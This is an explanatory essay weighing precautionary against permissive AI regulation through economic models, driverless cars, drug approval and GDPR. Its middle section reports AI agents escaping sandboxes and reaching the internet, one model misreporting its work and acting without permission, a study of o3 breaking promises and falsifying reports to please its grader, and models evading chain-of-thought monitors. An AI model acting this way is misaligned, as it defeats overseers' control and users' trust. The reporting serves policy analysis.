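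The conflict comes from the extreme versions. One version of the precautionary principle, from 2002, would prohibit a risky activity until science showed that the damage "will not occur". That standard is stricter than the one criminal courts apply, and no AI developer could meet it. At the other extreme, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in 2019 that speculative concerns should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. Each version in effect treats one error, either allowing harm or delaying benefits, as infinitely bad, so no evidence about the other can matter.

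Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product on a limited scale, usually for about six months, while the regulator watches. By 2024, 142 were operating worldwide, many for financial services. A sandbox would suit the banking agent, because limiting the number of customers limits the possible loss. Kaivanto argues that sandboxes can handle specific applications of a general-purpose model but not the model itself, because nobody can list all its uses or estimate the loss from each mistake.

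### Sunstein's objection to strong precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. An AI system that looks for tumours in medical scans may miss some that a doctor would have found, but if hospitals don't use it, doctors may miss some that it would have found. A rule against anything that might endanger health therefore forbids both using the system and leaving it unused. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice the dangers of new things and take familiar ones for granted.

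A supporter of the Wingspread Statement could reply that it puts the burden of proof on people who propose an activity, and that doing nothing is not an activity. This makes the rule consistent, but a regulator's decision to withhold approval is also an act, and the supporter must still explain why a death from a missing product counts for less than a death from a faulty one.

Sunstein proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes instead. When some outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can assign them probabilities, he argued, regulators should give special weight to avoiding the worst case, as long as the cost is tolerable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a similar rule in 2006, with the added condition that people care relatively little about the gains they give up. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle to the threat of human extinction from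 AI, on the ground that governments have already extended it from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies.

The narrower rule answers much of the objection. Few ordinary decisions risk a catastrophe on both sides, and the tumour detector would not trigger the rule. The problem partly returns for frontier AI, because opponents of regulation predict a catastrophe too, namely unchecked central control. AI might also help prevent some other disaster, such as a pandemic. A regulator facing two possible catastrophes has to judge which is more likely, and the rule was supposed to avoid such estimates. Gardiner's extra condition is also hard to meet for AI, since AI's supporters expect cures for major diseases and care a great deal about them.

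Regulators should count the dangers of a precaution along with those of the technology. Kaivanto gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator chemicals that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. The replacements did a tenth of the damage to ozone, or none, but some were toxic in animal tests, and their cost made refrigeration spread more slowly in poor countries. Few people would conclude that the phase-out was wrong, but any assessment of it has to include these harms. By the same reasoning, an assessment of a licensing system for AI should include the dangers of the power it gives to the licensing authority.

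### Adopting a risky technology gradually

A whole economy can compromise between release and delay by adopting a technology in stages. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled how fast it should do so. In their model, the technology makes output grow faster but carries a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Each sector using the technology would then suffer damage of between one and five times its output, and half of these sectors could not return to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after finding that they harmed learning.

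Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming and λ the rate at which it would arrive, then

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ).

With λ at 5% a year, the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then extend it as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. At 3.8% growth, it takes almost 60 years.

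In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, while in a fast-growing economy a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long future it protects. This holds only if the damage is large and rises with capability. The model also requires growth to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, here 4%, so with these settings it cannot describe the explosive growth that some people expect from AI.

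The 40 and 60 years should not be read as a timetable, because they depend on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however little it uses the technology. This favours waiting, because it rules out the possibility that delay slows learning. But if nobody uses a technology, a decade without harm may not show that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman made the assumption mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early use could speed up learning or increase the danger.

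Their conclusion about companies is more robust because it does not depend on how people learn. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. If the maker of the banking agent would have to pay only a tenth of a $1 billion loss, it would value immediate release at $90 million instead of $45 million, and it wouldn't wait even for a perfect study. A tax or full liability could correct this in principle. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when the government cannot set a separate tax for each sector, temporarily banning the technology in only the most dangerous sectors can be better than no regulation.

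### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considered the extreme case, in which AI either makes people much richer or kills everyone, and asked what probability of extinction a society should accept. His answer is again the threshold B/(B + H), where B is the extra well-being AI would bring and H is all the well-being people would have had without it.

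Everything depends on how much people gain from becoming richer, which γ measures. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. If γ is 2 or more, well-being rises quickly towards a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. Jones assumed that consumption would otherwise grow by 2% a year and that 1% of people die each year. These are the highest risks of extinction worth taking:

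| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, growth of 10% a year raises the value of what people would be risking by only about a twentieth, and even infinite wealth adds little more. Wealth alone is therefore a poor reason to risk extinction. Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing because they imply that people should accept almost any risk short of certain death in exchange for unlimited consumption.

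Longer lives change the answer because they keep their value as people get richer. If AI halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise to more than a quarter. If AI lengthens lives, people who care strongly about future generations accept more risk, up to about 91% in one of Jones's examples, because all the later generations would live longer too.

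In a simpler version of the model, AI brings 10% growth and a fixed chance of extinction for each year that it runs. A society should keep running it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones puts that value at about 6 in the United States today. With a yearly risk of 1%, the limit is 10. If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years. With a yearly risk of 2%, the limit is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so they should not start. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Basing policy on any single estimate would be unwise, because a change from 1% to 2% can cut the recommended time from 40 years to zero.

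The table compares using AI with never using it, and most safety advocates propose neither. Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety research can still lower the risk. His figures can be used to estimate when a pause is worthwhile. If AI would cut yearly deaths from 1% of the population to 0.5%, an extra 0.5% of the population dies for each year of delay. Counting only people now alive, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. A pause that reduced the risk from 5% to 4% would pass this test, but if it only postponed the same risk, the extra deaths would bring no benefit. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, added pauses to Jones's model, and a correction in August 2025 reported that some pauses were optimal after all.

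Jones also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction far worse, since extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. They should accept less risk than the table shows.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide some of the best estimates of the harm from allowing a technology too early or too late. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, models American road deaths. In one scenario, companies begin selling driverless cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the cars become about 90% safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070. The delay leads to 520,000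 more deaths, even though people adopt the safer cars more quickly.

Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures for self-driving cars. Releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in the short run in most. This result assumes that the cars improve faster the more they drive, and that they are already slightly safer than human drivers when they go on sale. Both assumptions favour permissive regulation. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right time to release the cars was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

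By June 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. It calculates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about three, a reduction of 95%. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 93% fewer injuring pedestrians.

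These are the company's own calculations, but they use public crash reports and peer-reviewed methods. The comparison leaves out motorways and snow, and includes drunk and distracted human drivers. It also gives no separate figure for deaths. At the average American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three deaths over this distance, too few for a confident comparison. The evidence that the cars prevent injuries is still strong, so keeping them off the roads until they were flawless would have caused injuries.

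Waymo's record is weaker evidence for the permissive policy in RAND's model. Waymo tested with safety drivers on board, obtained permits where states required them and expanded city by city, rather than selling the general public cars that were 10% safer and letting them improve. Its rival Cruise had the kind of accident Kalra feared. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in 2024. Waymo kept operating, so the backlash against Cruise did not end the industry.

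Companies can correct faults after release, but imperfectly. Waymo cars were passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations, one while a pupil was crossing the road. Waymo said it had updated the software in every affected car by mid-November 2025, and in December it announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a year later the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. In the worked example, stopping the harm early kept the loss to $50 million. That figure holds only if the company finds the fault and its first repair succeeds.

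The banking agent resembles a driverless taxi in three relevant ways. One company controls it, each mistake does limited damage, and investigators can count its mistakes and compare them with those of people doing the same job. No single company controls a frontier model once its weights are published. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, a single use could do enormous damage, and years of harmless use would do little to show how likely that was. Waymo's record therefore supports permissive treatment of many AI applications once limited trials have gone well, but it provides little evidence about catastrophic risks.

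### New drugs

Thalidomide is the standard example of releasing a harmful product too soon. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. More than 10,000 children in dozens of countries were born with missing or malformed limbs and other injuries. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration received an application to sell the drug in 1960 and kept asking for better evidence. If she had not objected, the law at the time would have let the company begin selling after 60 days. Doctors had handed out samples in trials, but the agency found only 17 affected births in the country. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug works and to obtain approval before selling it.

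Delay can kill patients too, as with misoprostol, but a later reform allows a better comparison because economists could estimate the harm from both delay and unsafe drugs. In 1992 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration to charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from earlier access, and lost at the very most 56,000 years to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe.

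Speed was clearly worth having, and the agency had gained it by employing more people to read the evidence, without lowering its standard of proof. A government can likewise reduce delays for AI by paying for enough competent evaluators, while leaving the burden of proof where it is.

The right standard also depends on how badly patients need a new treatment. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how much risk regulators should take of approving an ineffective drug. The conventional limit is 2.5%. They recommended 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few good treatments. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, they recommended 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than current practice. By the same logic, an AI system for an incurable disease should face an easier test than one that writes advertisements, if both carry the same risk.

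Drug trials give regulators controlled evidence about a fixed product, which AI evaluators mostly lack. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, and researchers can compare patients who take it with patients who take a placebo. A general-purpose AI model does different things for different users, its developer may replace it within months, and nobody can run a controlled trial of its effect on a whole society. Most drugs also harm mainly the people who take them, and supplies run out when the maker stops production, whereas copies of an AI model do not run out. Thalidomide permanently damaged each child it affected, but its total harm stopped growing once women stopped taking it.

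Kelsey's delay in approving thalidomide succeeded partly because other countries did not wait. Doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects in 1961 because women there had taken it. If every country had held it back without further study, nobody would have learned what it did. A country can likewise learn from AI banking agents that fail elsewhere. It cannot count on doing so with a system that spreads across borders, because the harm might have reached it by the time the evidence did.

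## How strong the evidence of danger is

Safety advocates' greatest fear is that an AI system will escape its developers' control. Until recently their arguments for taking this danger seriously were mainly theoretical, as Byrnes's are. In 2026 developers reported several cases in which models did things that nobody had asked for and that the developers had tried to prevent. None was a disaster, but they provide some evidence about how models behave and how well companies can contain them.

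### Failures of containment

Developers train and test AI agents in sandboxes, which are computer systems they try to seal off from the outside world. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a sandbox during cybersecurity tests. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, so the case is weak evidence of how a model on sale would behave. It is better evidence of how well sandboxes work, because a company that tests a model with reduced safeguards depends heavily on the sandbox to contain it.

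Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes in their own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The count is evidence that models take such actions, but it doesn't measure how often.

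OpenAI paused some of its work on 18 August after finding that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI paused training a second time a month later. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent training on a search task with a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). The company had improved its security after the attack on Hugging Face, but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training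 a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that the improvements were insufficient.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that frontier training runs now have no live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

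The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the September incident to a configuration error. People made the error, but the agent took advantage of it, so a sceptic who called the incident an ordinary security fault would be leaving out the agent's part. An agent that kept to the stored copy would not have used the gap. Training might lead an agent to use a chatbot simply because chatbots are useful for search tasks, so this agent need not have wanted freedom or power.

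The incident also supports part of the case for permissive regulation, since OpenAI found the fault, stopped work and repaired the system without a regulator ordering it to. But twice in one summer the company was wrong to believe that its existing controls were adequate.

### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

Tests before release can miss bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted. When staff began using it, they saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

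Two months later the tests did stop a release. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) explained in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. A banking agent with these faults might move a customer's savings without asking and then deny it.

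Safety advocates can point out that a more capable model behaved worse than an older one, while their opponents can reply that the developer noticed and gave up a product it was about to sell. Both points are correct, but Zeff described it as rare for a major developer to abandon a release over safety.

### Models that learn to please their grader

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores what the model does. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever is likely to score highly. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

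In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how a model had behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

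Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. If R is the share of trials in which the model broke its promise, the influence of the grader is

R(grader rewards completion) − R(grader rewards honesty).

The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in one reinforcement-learning run, without safety training.

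| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

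The study's first experiments, which came before the honesty test, are evidence against the idea that later versions simply take everything they read more seriously. They concerned trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and the researchers varied whose preferences were in conflict. The grader's influence grew during training, on average over 14 sets of tasks. The results changed much less when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The effect was also larger in models that other researchers had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. In one of them, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

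When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version, so it had not become more dishonest in general. A model like this may behave very well as long as somebody grades it accurately. The danger comes when nobody is grading it, or when it can fool the grader. Safety tests are also a kind of grading, so it could pass them for the wrong reason.

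The study covers one training run of an old model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the effect was weaker in some of them. Safety training might reduce it, although Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods would be enough. They also can't tell whether a model treats the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a way to protect some other goal. The agent that worries Byrnes most does the latter, behaving well so that people won't change it. The experiment confirms one step of his argument, that reward can teach a model to pursue the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that any model has a hidden plan.

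### Signs of improvement

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Its testers had put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often the models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is also better at hacking, so a more capable model does not necessarily behave worse.

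A rate of 3.1% is still high for a system that companies use many times a day. If every scenario carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one violation in 22 scenarios would be about 50%. But the testers had made violations easy, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which may partly explain good results. In one UK government evaluation, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 suspected this in 96% of cases.

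OpenAI's evidence is similarly mixed. GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. But it also had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of trouble, which made its behaviour harder to check. Under adversarial conditions, it could sometimes evade the monitors.

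### The sceptics' predictions

LeCun has long argued that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however large it became. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

His more general argument concerns errors. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

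(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1% chance of error, the chance of no errors is 37% over 100 tokens and 0.004% over 1,000. By this reasoning, long and reliable chains of thought should be practically impossible.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, followed in November. LeCun's formula is mathematically correct, but it wrongly assumes that errors are permanent. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model tries again, each step takes 1/(1 − e) attempts on average, where e is the error rate per step. At an error rate of 1%, 1,000 steps need only about 1,010 attempts.

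Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the results. Much other work can't be checked this way, and LeCun's doubts about the physical world have held up better. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis asked language models to control a simulated humanoid robot, the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). That is more than LeCun would have led people to expect, but the model still failed 39 times.

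Sutton made a different criticism when he told Patel in 2025 that language models learn what people would say instead of what will happen, have no real goals, and do not keep learning from their own experience. The new proofs do not refute him, because he treated mathematics as a special case in the same interview. A prover has a clear goal and works out the consequences of given assumptions, whereas the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned.

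But his account is less reassuring than it may sound, because developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning to models that began by imitating text. Højmark and colleagues saw the tendency to please the grader grow during that kind of training. If Sutton is right that imitation has limits, and companies rely more on reward, their models will become more like the agents that worry Byrnes.

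Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a broader sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (what people allow it to do). They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because a sensible company would not put a system in charge of something important before it had proved reliable in smaller matters.

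The slow pace of adoption fits their account. In the same month that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, Utah began a trial of an AI that may write new prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review.

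One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions has held up less well. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests, so the prediction may still hold as worded, but AI's advantage over skilled people is larger than their argument suggested.

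Their distinction between capability and power also needs qualifying. In September the agent got access to the internet without anyone at OpenAI deciding to give it, and so gained some power that people had tried to withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the company fixed the fault within days, as engineers do with any other technology.

To do serious harm of the kind safety advocates fear, an AI system would need not only great ability but also a tendency to act against people's wishes and an opportunity to do so. A chess program that can beat every human player, for example, is not dangerous. The mathematical proofs are evidence only of ability. The tendency can fall as ability rises, as it did in Mythos 5.2, or rise with it, as in GPT-6.1 Astra. Ability also affects opportunity, because a model that is better at finding flaws in software will probably be better at finding them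 in a sandbox.

LeCun has also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, which he thinks humans have because they evolved as social animals. Nothing in 2026 disproved this. But the September incident suggests that a model can cross a boundary without any such wish, if doing so helps with its task. Experts still disagree enormously about how far a model would go and whether people could stop it.

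### Expert estimates of catastrophe

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to estimate various risks, debate them and revise their answers.

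| Respondents | Date | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI specialists | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
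| AI specialists | 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |

The second row describes one way the outcome in the first row could happen, so it should not be more probable. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, but the result still suggests that many had no firm number in mind. Only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

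Individual experts differ even more. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 of more than 10% within a decade, although he considered current models low-risk. LeCun told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." Alignment researchers may have chosen the field because they were already worried, and those who build AI may prefer to think it harmless.

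Superforecasters have a poor record on AI. In the 2022 tournament they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Models reached that standard in July 2025. Benjamin Todd, who scored more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. This record is a reason to distrust superforecasters' dates for future capabilities, but a weaker reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk, because a person can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that people will control it.

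Both surveys are also older than the incidents and proofs of 2026, and nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against past cases. The figures show that concern is common among AI researchers as well as campaigners, but they are much too uncertain to decide policy on their own. With γ at 2 and growth of 10% a year, for example, Jones's highest acceptable risk was 4.9%, almost the same as the researchers' median and about 13 times the superforecasters' median.

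### How much evidence to demand

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), published in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and their co-authors argue that governments should base AI rules on evidence and write rules that produce more of it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They accept that standards of evidence vary between areas of policy and that incomplete evidence is no excuse for doing nothing.

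In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers find some harms much easier to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented harm until it happens. They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent years calling for more research to delay regulation.

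The evidence from 2026 partly supports them. Outsiders would probably not have learned of the September incident if OpenAI had kept quiet. Højmark and colleagues needed unreleased versions of o3, which only OpenAI could supply. A government that waited for independent researchers to prove the danger would be relying on people who mostly cannot get the material. But OpenAI did publish embarrassing findings and share its models, so companies sometimes disclose things that make them look bad.

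Sceptics can fairly object that a lack of evidence for a danger should cast some doubt on it, since otherwise any imagined disaster could justify any restriction. Casper and his co-authors avoid most of this problem because they mainly want rules that would reveal whether the dangers are real, such as duties to document and report. These rules are much less burdensome than a ban, so a government can reasonably adopt them on weaker evidence. Casper's and Bommasani's groups largely agree on such measures, but they would find it harder to agree on what a government should do if the reports remained ambiguous while models became much more capable.

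On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI doubts that AI can match the rigour of those industries soon. The requirement would put the burden of proof on developers even before they had a product to sell.

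A safety case is reliable only if its assumptions are true. According to Prokerala, OpenAI already had a safety case for the training run it stopped on 20 September. The case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An outside reviewer could have asked for a test of the first assumption before the run began.

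## Whether regulation slows useful AI

Preparing a safety case takes time that skilled people could otherwise spend improving the product. Opponents of precautionary regulation expect this extra work to hold back useful AI. Most attempts to test this claim focus on the European Union, because it regulates digital technology more heavily than the United States does.

### How rules could hinder or help

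Compliance can take engineers away from research. The maker of the AI banking agent might have to document its training data, test results and safeguards, and update the documents whenever the agent changed. Some of this work makes customers safer, but some repeats what other laws already require. N26, a German online bank, estimated that one assessment in the EU's AI Act overlaps by about 90% with existing rules for German banks, as Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) report in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*.

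Regulatory approval can delay a product's launch after the engineers have finished building it. A company may also avoid regulated uses, for example by selling an agent that gives budgeting advice but doesn't handle money. Lawmakers sometimes want companies to avoid these uses, but it is a loss when the use would have been safe. A company that doesn't know what the rules will require may also postpone its investment until it does.

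Rules could also speed up the spread of AI. Customers may be more willing to trust an agent with their savings if someone independent has checked it. A common standard spares companies from meeting many different ones. The software company SAP told Hacker and his co-authors that it would rather comply with one European law than with 27 national ones. A rule can also redirect research instead of reducing it, as carbon prices have moved inventors from combustion engines towards cleaner technology.

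In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) go further and call regulation the foundation of innovation. One of their examples is aviation. In 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and the chance in the United States and the EU is now about 1 in 29 million. Airlines prospered under strict safety rules, but engines, radar and weather forecasts improved over the same years, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the rules contributed. Eguiluz and colleagues also count only responsible innovation as innovation. By that definition, blocking a harmful product doesn't reduce innovation, but that doesn't help a regulator who cannot yet tell whether the product is harmful.

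### Apps after Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to apply in May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. It covers any company that processes the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The GDPR is not fully precautionary, because developers can usually release an app without prior approval. But it has been in force for much longer than any European law on AI, so economists have had time to study it.

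*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%.

They explain the fall with a simple model. A developer launches an app if its expected revenue, r, exceeds the cost of developing it. The law raises that cost to C and reduces revenue by Δ, partly because developers need users' consent before they can use personal data for advertising. The developer now launches the app only if

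r − Δ > C.

Suppose an app costs €10,000 to develop and should earn €12,000. If the law adds €1,500 to the cost and takes €1,000 from the revenue, an expected profit of €2,000 becomes a loss of €500, and the developer drops the idea.

Developers can only guess which apps will succeed, so some of the apps they abandon because of the EU's data protection law would have become popular. If they knew in advance, the law would remove only the least valuable apps and users would lose little. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the number of all new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would get 32% less benefit from the app market. This figure depends on their model of demand and leaves out whatever people gain from better privacy. Apps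 became less intrusive after the law, though part of that change continued an earlier trend.

The study's main weakness is that it has no good comparison group. The law applies to anyone with European users, so hardly any apps were exempt, and Janßen and colleagues had to rely mostly on comparing the store before and after the law took effect. Anything else that changed in mid-2018, such as Google's own policy on low-quality apps, could look like an effect of the law.

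Their survey of 650 German app developers makes a real effect more plausible. One developer in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the damage. The fall in new apps matters more than the loss of old ones, many of which probably had few users.

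### AI patents after the same law

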